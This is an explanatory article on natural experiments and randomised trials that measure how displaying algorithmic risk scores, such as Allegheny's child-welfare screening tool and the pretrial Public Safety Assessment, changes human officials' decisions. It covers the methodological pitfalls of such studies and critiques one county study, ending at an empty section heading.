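# Natural experiments on showing or withholding algorithmic scores from decision-makers

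## Risk scores, the people who see them, and why a score is sometimes hidden

A risk score is a number, computed from records, that estimates how likely a stated outcome is, such as a defendant missing a court date or a court removing a child from home within two years. Berk (2016), in *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions*, traces the use of risk scores in American parole decisions to the 1920s. Today's scores use far more data, and they go to judges and child-abuse hotline workers as well as parole boards. These officials still make the decisions, and the score is only advice.

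To measure how much a score influences officials' decisions, researchers need to compare those decisions with ones made in similar cases where the official did not see the score. Agreement between decisions and scores is not enough, since an experienced official and a decent model will agree about many cases without either having influenced the other. Agencies fairly often produce cases in which the score goes unseen, mostly by accident. Studies that use these cases are natural experiments, meaning that circumstances, rather than the researcher, determine who receives the thing being studied, in this case the score.

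### A call to the hotline

Suppose a teacher in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, calls the child-protection hotline about two siblings who often miss school and arrive hungry. State law would require an investigation if the teacher had alleged abuse or severe neglect. Reports of lesser neglect, truancy and parental substance use are instead classed as general protective services. Call screening staff can choose whether to investigate such a report (screen it in) or close it (screen it out), according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024). Staff had this choice for 11,751 of the 15,768 calls the county received in 2017, according to the department's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019).

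The screener who takes the call already has the teacher's account and a database that links county records on child welfare, mental health, drug and alcohol treatment, homelessness and more for everybody named in the report. In *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), the county says that staff could not review all this information efficiently and had no common way of weighing it. A father's recent criminal record might prompt an investigation of one report but go unnoticed in the next.

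The Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), which the county introduced in August 2016, condenses those records into a number from 1 to 20. The tool weights facts that the screener could, in principle, have found through a patient search.

A team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology built the tool from nearly 77,000 referrals made between 2010 and 2014. They tested about 800 variables and used 112 in the first version, which had two regression models. One estimated the chance that a child would enter foster care or another placement within two years if the county screened the report in. The other estimated the chance of a new report within two years if the county screened it out. The tool sorted each model's estimates into 20 equal groups, scored from 1 to 20, so a score of 20 put a child in the top 5 percent. The screener saw only the highest score from either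 model for any child in the report. If the highest scores for two children were 12 and 16, the screener saw 16.

So a 16 in those years could mean a high chance of removal from home, or only a high chance of another phone call. Version 2 replaced the first version in late 2018 and dropped the second model, partly because staff saw little reason to investigate on the basis of its high scores. The first version also ignored the allegation in the current call, and trainers told screeners that the score summarised only family history. Screeners asked the county to include the allegation, and Version 2 did so.

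The model was moderately accurate. The county reports an area under the curve of 70 percent for the first version and 76 percent for the second. This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen child who was later placed than to one who was not, so random guessing would get 50 percent.

The screener runs the tool after collecting information and rating the report's risk and safety by hand, then makes a recommendation to a supervisor, who decides whether the report goes forward. If it does, the investigators and the courts never see the score.

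When a placement score was 18 or more, the county's software displayed a recommendation, worded as "mandatory screen-in". Supervisors could override it at their discretion if they documented the decision, and they often did. Over the life of the first version, they screened in 61 percent of the "mandatory" reports, 31 percent of the low-scoring ones and 41 percent overall. Under the rules that Allegheny County Department of Human Services described in April 2024, a score of 18 to 20 with a child under 16 in the household produces a "high-risk protocol" alert, which the screener sees instead of the score. The software then defaults to screening in. A matching low-risk protocol defaults to screening out when the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven. Supervisors can override either default.

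The same 2024 paper lists the tool's aims as fewer missed cases of maltreatment, fewer intrusive investigations of families where maltreatment is unlikely, and more consistent use of data by screeners. The county's current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, adds that the tool should "support, not replace, professional judgment". That page also describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm. This is imprecise, because the model predicts removal by a court, which depends on what investigators and judges do as well as on what happens to the child. The county did check the scores against hospital records and found that higher scores were associated with more injuries. Children with a placement score of 20 had a hospital event for self-inflicted injury or suicide at a rate of 0.65 percent, compared with 0.03 percent for children with a score of 1.

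### A judge after an arrest

The other main setting is the courtroom, where a judge must decide whether a defendant spends the months before trial at home or in jail. The judge has the arrest report and some criminal history. *Examining the Predictive Validity of the Public Safety Assessment* describes the older approach as relying on limited criminal history and intuition.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which Arnold Ventures developed from 746,525 cases in more than 300 jurisdictions, is a much smaller instrument than Allegheny's. *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), from APPR, the pretrial-policy group that publishes guidance on the tool, lists nine factors. They are the defendant's age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was pending, earlier felony convictions, earlier misdemeanor convictions, earlier violent convictions, an earlier sentence to incarceration,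 recent missed court dates, and older missed court dates. The PSA uses these to produce a score of 1 to 6 for failure to appear in court, another score of 1 to 6 for a new arrest, and a flag for elevated risk of a new violent arrest. Utah Courts' *Utah Public Safety Assessment Frequently Asked Questions* notes that the tool does not use race, ethnicity or geography.

APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) requires the report to show the three results separately, along with the defendant's result on each of the nine factors, so a judge can see everything that went into them. Screeners in Allegheny cannot see what went into their tool's score. Researchers who interviewed them found that they did not know which data the tool used or how it weighted them, and that some reran it with slightly altered entries to find out.

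The PSA also separates the score from the recommendation more clearly than the AFST does. A national formula produces the scores, and each jurisdiction draws up its own table, called a Release Conditions Matrix, to match them to actions, as APPR's *How the PSA Works* explains. In an example from an APPR leaflet on the Public Safety Assessment, a defendant who scores 1 for failure to appear and 2 for new arrest qualifies for release on recognizance, which means release on a promise to return, while one who scores 5 and 6 goes to supervision by pretrial services. Another county could attach different conditions to the same scores. Judges may depart from the table, since a judge always makes the final decision, according to the Arnold Foundation's *The Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*.

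### How a score comes to be missing, late or wrong

Before a tool launches, officials make the same kind of decision without it. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) compared decisions before and after Allegheny's launch to study racial disparities in screening.

Sometimes only some staff can see a tool's scores. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes a large county in the western United States that introduced a 1-to-20 score in December 2021. Because of a limitation in the county's case management system, teams that met in the morning could see the score but those that met in the afternoon could not.

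A score may also arrive too late. While Pennsylvania was phasing in computer forecasts of re-arrest for its parole board in the second half of 2012, Berk found that some inmates' forecasts were ready only after their hearings. Allegheny had delays too. In late 2017 its screeners, short of staff and overwhelmed by calls, began sorting reports by apparent seriousness before running the tool. Some reports in the "likely not serious" pile turned out a week or two later to be high-risk on the AFST.

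Or the score appears on time and is wrong, as happened in Allegheny when a data fault fed incorrect inputs to the model.

Finally, researchers can withhold the score on purpose. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial in which child-protection workers could see a score for a random set of families. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo ran another trial in Northampton County, described in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (2026). It covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months, and supervisors received a score alongside the standard case records. Researchers have also run trials of the PSA in courts. Randomisation removes most of the doubt about whether the two groups of cases were alike to begin with.

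When a score is missing by accident, the cases without scores may still differ from those with them, depending on why the score was missing. Allegheny's tool produces no score when the county holds nothing beyond basic demographic data on anyone in the report, which was true of about one report in ten in April 2017. Staff screened in only 23 percent of these reports, compared with 41 percent of all reports, but that difference can't be credited to the score because families without a file differ from families with one. The Pennsylvania delays look closer to chance, though not perfectly so, because inmates serving time for violent offences had priority for the new forecasts.

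### Scoring the cases that nobody scored

To make these comparisons useful, researchers need to distinguish among cases without a visible score. They can do so because a model of this kind is a fixed set of weights. Applying the weights to the records behind a call from 2015 gives the score that the screener would have seen if the tool had existed. A withheld score is one that exists or can be computed in this way, but that nobody displayed at the time of the decision. Haim and Vaithianathan had one for every referral in their data, including those from before the launch.

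Researchers can then compare calls with the same score before and after a launch. Suppose that before the launch, staff screened in 60 of every 100 calls that would have scored 19, and that afterwards they screened in 70 of every 100 calls that did score 19. If nothing else changed, the ten extra investigations per 100 calls are the display effect, the change caused by showing the score. The same comparison at a score of 3 might show a fall, and an average over all scores would hide both changes.

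A score computed afterwards still only approximates what the screener would have seen. The county notes that its historical datasets contain complete, finalised entries for each call and do not show how incomplete the file was while the screener was on the phone. Pennsylvania also expunges unfounded reports after a year and 120 days, and the AFST cannot use expunged reports, so a score recalculated several years later could draw on less history than the original would have.

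### Two opposed expectations

Agencies that use risk scores respond to concerns about wrong scores by noting that a person makes the final decision. This protects against errors only if that person can tell when a score is wrong and is willing to overrule it. Someone who always follows the score won't correct its errors, and if they ignore it, the score has no effect on decisions.

Psychologists and computer scientists have documented both failings, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reviews the research. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when available information would show it to be wrong. It produces two kinds of error. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem, or fails to act on it, because the machine did not flag it. For example, the teacher's call comes with a score of 3, and the screener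 passes over a detail that would otherwise have prompted a visit. In an error of commission, the person acts on a mistaken flag. For example, the county investigates a family because the score is 19, although the caller's own account gives an innocent explanation.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to ignore a tool's recommendations after seeing that they can be wrong. People do this even with clear evidence that the tool outperforms human judgment, but less often when they have some control over its output.

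The type of task is a weak guide to whether people at a hotline or in a courtroom will show automation bias or aversion to algorithms. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that most evidence of automation bias comes from diagnostic tasks, such as reading cockpit instruments, where a right answer exists and a person could in principle find it. Evidence of aversion comes mostly from forecasting, where even an excellent model will often be wrong. Screening calls and releasing defendants both involve forecasts, which suggests aversion. Allegheny's screeners also had some reason to distrust their tool. In a survey early in 2017, nearly three-quarters said that they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, another 11 percent said they frequently did, and only half were confident that the tool could assess risk. But complex tasks and time pressure encourage over-reliance, and hotline work involves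 plenty of both.

Supervisors may also override a score for reasons other than aversion to algorithms. The score covers one consideration among several, and the county never asked its staff to follow it in all cases. Supervisors turned down about four in ten "mandatory" reports, and many of these involved older children and allegations that the supervisors did not consider abuse or neglect. The county replies that, according to hospital data, these children are at elevated risk of serious injury. The override rate alone cannot establish whether the supervisors were discounting good evidence or correctly judging that a child-abuse investigation was the wrong response to a troubled teenager.

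A person may also rely on scores more in some parts of the scale than in others. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that caseworkers disregarded the scores in the middle of the distribution.

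## Agreement with a score is not the same as influence by it

Suppose a supervisor in Allegheny sees a score of 19 and sends an investigator to the family. Whether the score influenced her depends on what she would have done with the same report but no score. If she would have sent the investigator anyway, the score did not affect her decision, even though her decision agreed with it.

Statisticians express this with potential outcomes, the results that would follow under each of several conditions, only one of which occurs. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, apply the idea to a judge who sees the PSA in some cases and not in others. D(1) is the decision an official would make in a given case with the score visible, and D(0) is the decision in the same case with the score hidden. Each equals 1 for the stricter decision,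 such as investigating a family or requiring cash bail, and 0 for the milder one. The display effect is D(1) − D(0). It equals 1 if seeing the score turns a closed report into an investigation, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 if the decision stays the same.

The supervisor cannot decide the same report both with and without knowing its score, so nobody can observe this difference in a single case. Researchers instead estimate its average over many similar cases.

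Agreement is much easier to measure than influence, since it takes only a list of scores, a list of decisions, and a rule for which scores count as a suggestion to investigate, such as 11 or more out of 20. Someone has to choose that threshold, and moving it can change the agreement rate even when every decision stays the same.

### Agreement of 82 percent, an effect of 4 points

Suppose that 780 of 1,000 decisions would match the score's suggestion if officials could not see the score, and 820 would match if they could. Showing the score then has a net effect on agreement of 4 percentage points, even though officials who see it agree with it 82 percent of the time.

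The increase of 40 matches is a net change. Showing the score must have brought some of the 220 decisions that disagreed with the hidden score into line with it. It may also have moved some of the 780 that agreed away from it, perhaps because a supervisor distrusts the tool and tends to decide against it. The moves towards the score must outnumber the moves away by 40, but the counts could be 40 and 0, 100 and 60, or even 220 and 180. Display could therefore have changed anything from 40 to 400 of the 1,000 decisions. At most 220 decisions could have switched into agreement, so at least 600 of the 820 matches would have happened anyway.

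Real figures look similar. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that gave a judge the PSA in roughly half of cases. The judge's bail decisions matched the PSA-based recommendation in 69.9 percent of cases when the PSA was hidden and 75.5 percent when it was visible. The increase of 5.6 points has a standard error of 2.0, so the true increase could plausibly be from about 2 to 9.5 points.

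Even the 69.9 percent agreement rate makes the judge and the tool look more closely matched than they were. In the cases where the recommendation was hidden, the PSA favoured release on a signed promise, without cash bail, 63.5 percent of the time. A judge who released everyone on those terms without reading the files would have agreed with the PSA nearly as often as the real judge did.

Two officials can also agree with a tool equally often but be influenced by different recommendations. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) lists the decisions a person might make under a recommendation to act, a recommendation not to act, and no recommendation. With two possible decisions in each condition, there are eight patterns. Suppose two supervisors agree with every recommendation they see, but without one, the first would close the report and the second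 would investigate it. A recommendation to investigate then changes only the first supervisor's decision, and a recommendation to close the report changes only the second's.

### An effect that leaves the total unchanged

Many evaluations measure the average rate at which officials investigate or detain, which can hide a real effect. Suppose an office handles another 1,000 reports, as follows.

| Reports | Number | Screened in, score hidden | Screened in, score visible |
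|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring | 200 | 120 (60%) | 144 (72%) |
| All others | 800 | 360 (45%) | 336 (42%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 480 (48%) | 480 (48%) |

The average effect of displaying the score is zero. But 24 more of the highest-scoring families are investigated and 24 fewer of the others are, so displaying the score has changed at least 48 decisions.

The Dane County judge required cash bail at nearly the same overall rate with the PSA recommendation hidden (25.2 percent) as with it visible (25.6 percent), but agreed with the recommendation more often when it was visible. Where the PSA recommended cash bail, the judge required it in 43 percent of cases without seeing the recommendation and 52 percent after seeing it. Where the PSA recommended release without cash, the judge required cash bail in 15 percent of cases without seeing the recommendation and 11 percent after seeing it.

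An average can also dilute an effect that occurs in only part of the score range. In the Northampton County trial, Baron and colleagues found that access to the score increased foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the rest. If a score raised a decision rate by 12 percentage points for the top 5 percent of cases and had no effect on the others, the overall rate would rise by 0.6 percentage points, and few trials could detect that.

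Splitting cases by score does not always reveal influence either. In *Better Together?*, access to the tool left the overall investigation rate unchanged and did not increase investigations of high-scoring children. But it changed which children the teams investigated, with more investigations of children who came to harm and fewer of those in better health. Judging by the teams' discussion notes, workers seem to have paid more attention to what the score left out, such as recent changes in the household, because it already summarized the family's history. If so, the score influenced decisions without bringing them closer to its predictions, and an agreement rate would not have detected that influence.

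### What each comparison assumes

The simplest design compares cases with the same score before and after a launch. It works only if nothing else that affects decisions changed at the same time. This condition is hard to meet because a launch usually brings training and new procedures, and managers may be watching more closely. News of a child's death in the same month could also make screeners stricter. At best, the comparison measures the combined effect of the score and the other changes that came with it.

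A difference-in-differences design addresses some of this by adding a comparison group. If screening-in rises from 40 to 46 percent in a county that launches a tool, and from 40 to 44 percent in a neighbouring county that does not, the estimated effect is the extra 2 points. The design assumes parallel trends, meaning that the two counties would have changed by the same amount without the tool. A triple-difference design subtracts a further comparison, in case the groups were already following different trends.

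Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, used both designs around Allegheny's launch and found that the tool reduced racial disparities in screening, case openings and removals from home. Such estimates measure changes in the gap between groups. If a launch raised investigation rates for Black and white children by ten percentage points each, the estimated effect on disparities would be zero despite a large display effect.

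When access depends on the time of day, as in the county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, researchers can compare morning and afternoon sessions within the same office. They must assume that the sessions would have changed in parallel without the score, even though overnight calls may differ from those during school hours.

Some tools attach a colour or label to each band of scores, so researchers can also compare cases just above and just below a threshold. In the county Haim and Vaithianathan studied, the display turned from orange to red when the model's probability passed 0.73. Reports at 0.72 and 0.74 should be nearly alike apart from the colour, so a jump in decisions at the threshold is probably due to the colour. The design fails if anything else changes at the threshold, or if staff can push a report across it, for instance by rerunning the tool with altered entries, as some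 screeners did in Allegheny. There may also be few reports close to the threshold. Haim and Vaithianathan used reports within 0.10 of it, but reports at 0.64 and 0.82 are not nearly alike, so their estimates depend on how well a straight line fits the decisions on each side. Since officials see a score on both sides of the threshold, the comparison measures the effect of the label, not the effect of showing a score.

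Faults like Allegheny's cause screeners to see the wrong score in some cases. Researchers can compute the assessed score, which the model should have produced from correct inputs, and compare it with the score that screeners saw. Suppose two reports both have an assessed score of 10, but the screen displayed 10 for one and 15 for the other. If screeners investigate the second kind more often, the displayed score is the likely reason. This design, too, compares one visible score with another. It works only if the fault was unrelated to anything else that affects the decision. If the fault mostly hit families with long criminal records, the effect of the wrong score would be mixed with the effect of the records.

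A randomised trial needs no assumption about trends or faults, but researchers must still decide what to randomise, usually access to the score. Workers in *Better Together?* were free to ignore the tool, and they recorded a score in their notes in at least 73 percent of the cases where it was available. The effect of access is therefore an average over teams that looked at the score and teams that did not. If access changes nothing for teams that never look, dividing its effect by the share of teams that looked gives the effect on those that did. For example, a 6-point effect with 75 percent use becomes 8 points. If some teams looked at the score but forgot to write it down, the recorded share is too low, and dividing by it exaggerates the effect.

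Researchers who study outcomes, such as injuries or missed court dates, as well as decisions usually also assume that the score affects the outcome only through the recorded decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues point out that a judge could break this assumption by telling a defendant about the recommendation, since the defendant might then behave differently. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* mentions changes in effort and timing. For example, a supervisor might investigate a family whether or not she sees the score, but send somebody today instead of on Friday if she sees a 19. The child's outcome might then differ even though the recorded decision is the same.

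### When people can guess the hidden score

A different problem arises when the same people decide some cases with visible scores and others without, as can happen in time-of-day comparisons and randomised trials. They may have seen many other scores before deciding a case whose score is hidden.

A screener who has used a tool several hundred times will notice that families with a long agency history tend to get high scores. When such a family arrives without a score, she can estimate one from memory. She is then no longer deciding as someone without the tool would, and D(0) has moved towards D(1). Researchers call this contamination of the comparison group. If she could guess every hidden score correctly, the measured display effect would be zero, however heavily she relied on the scoring pattern.

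Conditions for learning were quite good in *Better Together?*. Workers knew what information went into the model, and most of its predictive power came from families' past involvement with child protection. The teams handling families with visible scores and those handling families with hidden scores were drawn from the same pool of about 170 workers. Any learning would have narrowed the difference between the two groups, so the trial may understate the tool's effect.

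Haim and Vaithianathan think contamination unlikely in their county, because staff screened only several times a month and used the tool sparsely over a fairly short period. But they also report that the tool's effects faded, and one explanation they offer is that screeners had internalised the predictions. That explanation is in tension with their view on contamination, because screeners who had absorbed the scoring pattern would also apply it in sessions without a score. The gap between sessions with and without scores would then close even though the tool still influenced decisions. It would also close if screeners had stopped paying attention to the scores, and the comparison cannot distinguish between the two.

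Families can contaminate a comparison group as well. Children in *Better Together?* appeared in an average of 2.2 reports during the trial. If each report had been randomised separately with even odds, a family with three reports would have had a seven-in-eight chance of at least one visible score, and few families would have had none. The trial therefore assigned each household once and kept it in the same group for later reports. A concurrent trial by Fitzpatrick and colleagues, of a similar tool in another agency, randomised by team and day, so families could change groups between reports. Keeping each household in one group protects the comparison between families, but it doesn't address what the workers have learned.

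### How a trial's design can change its result

Most trials show scores in about half of cases, while an agency that adopts a tool normally shows them in every case. An official might respond differently in the two situations. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) models how much this could matter.

In their model, a judge has a default decision for each case, and the tool has a recommended one. Where the two conflict, the judge follows the recommendation with some probability, which Raji and Liu call responsiveness. Earlier studies mostly treated this as a fixed trait of the judge. Raji and Liu let it depend on the cases the judge has already seen, in one of three ways:

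- Under treatment exposure, responsiveness rises with the share of past cases in which the judge saw a score. A judge who sees scores only now and then may ignore them for the sake of consistency.
- Under capacity constraint, responsiveness falls as the judge sees more high-risk predictions, because there is a limit to how many the judge can act on.
- Under low trust, responsiveness falls as the judge sees more predictions turn out wrong.

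Any of these breaks the assumption of no interference, which trials normally make: that showing a score in one case does not affect the decision in another. The resulting estimate can be too high or too low.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that across all cases the tool would recommend detaining 20 percentage points more defendants than the judge would detain by default. The display effect is then 20 points multiplied by the judge's responsiveness. Suppose also that responsiveness depends on treatment exposure and equals 0.2 plus 0.4 times the share of cases with a visible score. In a trial that shows half the scores, responsiveness is 0.4 and the measured effect is 8 points. If every score were visible, responsiveness would be 0.6 and the effect would be 12 points, so the trial understates the effect of full display.

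Suppose instead that capacity is the constraint, that the tool flags half of all defendants as high-risk, and that responsiveness is 0.5 minus 0.4 times the share of cases in which the judge sees a flag. In the trial, the judge sees a flag in a quarter of cases, so responsiveness is again 0.4 and the measured effect is 8 points. When every score is visible, the judge sees a flag in half of cases, responsiveness drops to 0.3, and the effect is 6 points. The same trial result is therefore consistent with a larger or a smaller effect after full adoption. Low trust works like the capacity constraint, with the error rate in place of the rate of flags, but it requires the judge to learn how cases turned out, and a bail judge cannot find out whether a detained defendant would have returned to court.

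Imai and colleagues tested for interference in the Dane County data and found no significant sign of it. Raji and Liu reply that the test reshuffles the order of cases but keeps the share of visible scores the same. If responsiveness depends on that share, it stabilizes after the early cases, and the test can't detect the effect by reshuffling them. This seems right, and it means that a trial with one judge and one share of visible scores cannot show whether this kind of interference occurs.

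Their remedy is to randomise judges too, so that some see every score and others see none. The algebra above assumes that judges are identical apart from the cases they receive, but real judges differ a good deal in leniency. Comparing one judge who sees scores with one who does not would mostly measure that difference, so the remedy needs many judges.

To gauge the size of the problem, Raji and Liu ran a simulation that reassigned the Dane County cases to two or three hypothetical judges who saw scores in different shares of their cases. Changing the allocation altered the estimated effect on decisions by up to ten times for non-white women and hardly at all for white men. The tenfold figure calls for some caution because non-white women accounted for only 154 of the 1,891 cases analysed by Imai and colleagues, who considered this too few to estimate a separate effect. The simulation also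 treats the real judge's decisions as the default, including those made when the judge could see the PSA.

Another simulation varied the score at which the tool recommends detention. A lower threshold produces more recommendations to detain, which reduces the measured effect according to the main text but increases it according to the appendix. Raji and Liu describe the simulations as a numerical illustration of their model, not a basis for statistical conclusions. They assumed the three kinds of behaviour rather than finding them in this judge. They also assumed that the judge's decisions without a score were the same as before the trial. This leaves out the learning described earlier, which would reduce the measured effect further.

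### "People usually agree with the score, so they defer to it"

With these distinctions in hand, it is possible to take apart two common arguments about officials and scores. One runs as follows:

1. Officials' decisions match the score in most cases.
2. The decisions would match much less often if officials were not deferring to the score.
3. So officials usually defer to the score.

Premise 1 is often true, but the agreement rate also depends on things other than attitudes to the tool, such as limited capacity. If a tool flags half of all reports for investigation and the office has staff to investigate only 30 percent, agreement cannot exceed 80 percent, even if the office strictly works down the list from the highest score.

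The argument depends on premise 2, but the information that decision-makers share with the model undermines that premise. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that Allegheny's call workers have access to the administrative data that the tool condenses, and workers in *Better Together?* could look up nearly everything that went into their score. People who see the same information that the model uses will often reach conclusions that match its score. In Dane County, judges made stricter decisions in cases with higher PSA scores, whether or not they saw the scores.

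Before a score is launched, officials have no scoring pattern to learn, so their agreement with it cannot be deference. If their decisions from that period already matched the score 78 percent of the time, premise 2 is false. Agreement with hidden scores is weaker evidence against premise 2 in any trial where one person alternates between visible and hidden scores, because that person may have learned the pattern and be deferring to it.

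If some officials move towards the score while others react against it, the agreement rate will understate how many are deferring to it.

The conclusion could still be true in a way the display effect does not measure. A supervisor who sees a 19, skips the file and screens the report in has deferred to the score, but the display effect is zero if the file would have led her to the same decision. Her habit changes a decision only when the score and the file would lead to different ones, for instance because the score is wrong, so agreement across ordinary cases is no evidence for or against the habit.

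### "Showing the score changes little, so people are in charge"

The opposite argument has the same shape:

1. The rate of investigation or detention hardly changes when officials can see the score.
2. If the score had much influence, the rate would change.
3. So officials are in charge of the decisions, and the score is not.

"Hardly changes" in premise 1 can mean that researchers measured a small effect precisely, or that they could not measure it well. In a trial with 1,000 cases in each group and a screen-in rate of 48 percent, the difference between groups has a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points, so a result of zero would not rule out an effect of 4 points.

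Premise 2 fails in the example of the 480 investigations, where increases at the top of the range cancelled decreases elsewhere. Fixed capacity makes such cancellation likely. Child-protection agencies cannot visit every family, so when an office has staff for 480 investigations, the score can change which families it investigates but not the total.

Limited capacity for investigations can also produce a spurious effect. For example, a team with 40 reports and room for 12 investigations might ordinarily investigate 6 from each half of the pile. If a trial shows scores for one half, and the team then investigates 7 from that half and 5 from the other, the measured effect is 2 in 20, or 10 percentage points. But if the team saw scores for all 40 reports, it would still carry out 12 investigations, so the average rate would not change.

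Learning weakens premise 2 further, because officials who have absorbed the scoring pattern will decide the same way whether or not they see the score. Showing the score will also change few decisions if it mostly confirms what officials have already concluded from the file, even among those who would defer to the score whenever it contradicted them.

The argument would be much stronger if decisions stayed the same in every part of the score range, among officials who had never used the tool and had room to investigate more families. That would be good evidence that they were making up their own minds, but it would not show that they were right to do so, since a screener who ignores an accurate score of 19 is also deciding independently.

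## When child-protection screeners could and could not see the score

Screeners may not open a score that is available on their computers, so making a score available can have a different effect from using it. Researchers estimate the effect of availability, called the intention-to-treat effect, by comparing cases in which screeners could have opened the score with cases in which they could not. They estimate the effect of use by comparing cases in which screeners opened the score with cases in which they did not.

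The effect of using the score is harder to estimate reliably than the effect of having it available, because staff choose when to look. Suppose a team can see scores for 100 reports but opens them only for the 40 it finds hardest. It investigates 20 of the hard reports (50 percent) and 18 of the 60 easy ones (30 percent). The investigation rate is 20 percentage points higher when the team uses the score, even if no score changed anyone's mind. The bias can also go in the other direction if teams don't open the score when an allegation is so serious that they must investigate. Comparing reports by whether the score was available avoids this problem, as long as something outside the team's control, such as a coin toss, determines availability.

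### Morning meetings and afternoon meetings

In the western county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, a screening team of a lead supervisor and up to three caseworkers has an hour to discuss up to four reports. The team reads the hotline worker's account of the call, the family's earlier reports and any criminal history. It can then close the report or send it to one of two tracks: a formal investigation called a High Risk Assessment, or an informal track called Family Assessment Response. A report sent to either track counts as screened in.

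From 16 December 2021, the lead supervisor of a morning session could open a dashboard that showed the score, a colour and a label ranging from "very low" to "very high". The county told supervisors to treat the score as one more piece of information and otherwise to run the discussion as before. Afternoon teams had no dashboard.

The data cover almost 130,000 child-referral records from October 2020 to September 2023, each for one child named in one report. Only about 22,800 have usable information on who led the meeting, and 12,243 records from after the launch have a morning or afternoon label. The main regressions use only 6,845 records, and Haim and Vaithianathan do not explain the reduction.

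These main regressions estimate the effect of using the tool, although the abstract presents the findings as effects of access. They compare the effect in each of the other four risk bands with the effect in the very-low-risk band. Without controls, the effect on the screen-in rate was 13.2 percentage points lower in the low-risk band than in the very-low-risk band. After Haim and Vaithianathan controlled for the supervisor, the date, the allegation, the reporter and the child's race, the difference shrank to 7.3 points, with a standard error of 3.9. The difference for the medium-risk band shrank similarly, from 13.8 points to 6.8. Neither of the two highest bands differs clearly from the very-low-risk band in any version of the regressions.

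The difference shrank, which suggests that some of it came from which supervisors used the tool and on which reports. Factors the county did not record could explain some of the rest.

An appendix estimates the effect of score availability using 22,792 records. The table below shows the estimated change in the screen-in rate for each band, in percentage points and with full controls. Each estimate is the baseline effect plus that band's difference from it.

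| Risk band | Effect of using the score | Effect of having it available |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | −1.8 | −3.7 |
| Low | −9.1 | −4.0 |
| Medium | −8.6 | −2.2 |
| High | −4.2 | +4.8 |
| Very high | −1.7 | +1.6 |

The large fall in the low and medium bands is much smaller in the availability column, and the estimates for the top two bands become positive. The regression tables give no margins of error for these sums, so most of the individual entries could be noise. The clearest availability result is that having the score available raised the screen-in rate in the high-risk band by 8.5 points relative to the very-low-risk band (standard error 3.2). Teams that followed the score would produce this pattern, which fits poorly with the abstract's statement that the effects did not extend to higher-risk referrals.

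The availability estimates do not support another of Haim and Vaithianathan's reported findings, that access to the score made screened-in families more likely to go to the informal track. Without controls, the share of all reports sent to the informal track fell from 33.1 to 29.7 percent when the score was available, while the share sent for formal investigation hardly changed, from 14.2 to 13.9 percent. The informal track received 70 percent of screened-in reports without the score and 68 percent with it. The regressions on score use show a shift from formal to informal handling in the low-risk band, but it disappears with full controls.

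### Why the morning comparison is weak

After the launch, morning teams screened in 48 percent of cases and afternoon teams 37 percent, although the average score was 11 in both. A difference-in-differences estimate would subtract from this 11-point gap the gap that existed before anyone had the tool. The tool would appear to have lowered screening-in by 2 points if the morning rate had been 13 points higher before the launch, or to have raised it by 2 points if the morning rate had been 9 points higher.

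The gap between mornings and afternoons before the launch is unknown, because the timestamps from that period were too unreliable to separate the two. Haim and Vaithianathan describe their design as difference-in-differences in the abstract and methods section, but write in their discussion of limitations that the timestamps made such a design impossible. Their equation has separate terms for morning sessions and for the period after the launch, but neither term appears in the results tables.

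The researchers try to compensate by comparing decisions made by the same supervisor. This helps if strict supervisors tend to choose mornings, but not if morning and afternoon reports differ. On quieter days, teams that ran out of time could pass reports to an afternoon or next-day session, so some afternoon reports may have been left over from earlier sessions.

The paper is also inconsistent about the direction of some effects. Among the 12,243 records with session labels, teams screened in 46 percent of cases when they used the tool and 39 percent when they did not. In the 6,845 records behind the main regressions, they screened in about 45 percent with the tool and 51.5 percent without it. The rate with the tool is almost the same in both samples, so the reversal comes from a change in the cases handled without it. Haim and Vaithianathan attribute the overall effect of using the tool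 to teams screening in low-risk referrals at a higher rate, but two sentences later they report a negative effect for the low-risk band.

The availability variable is also puzzling. Its regression implies a raw screen-in rate of 43.7 percent when the tool was available, but the rate should be 48 percent if "available" meant every labelled morning after the launch.

Haim and Vaithianathan propose using the morning session as an instrument, meaning something that changes whether teams use the score but does not otherwise affect their decisions. This would estimate the effect of using the score without comparing teams that chose to look at it with teams that did not. The paper's tables contain no estimates from this method, and the differences between mornings and afternoons would undermine it. The effects also faded over time, so a single estimate would not describe the whole period.

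None of this shows that the tool had no effect. The county's overall screening rates had no obvious break at the launch, which makes a very large effect on the total unlikely, but the study cannot establish the size of a smaller effect, or even its direction in a particular risk band. (A separate analysis of the same county's colour bands compares visible scores with each other, so it does not depend on the time of day.)

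### A trial that assigned access at random

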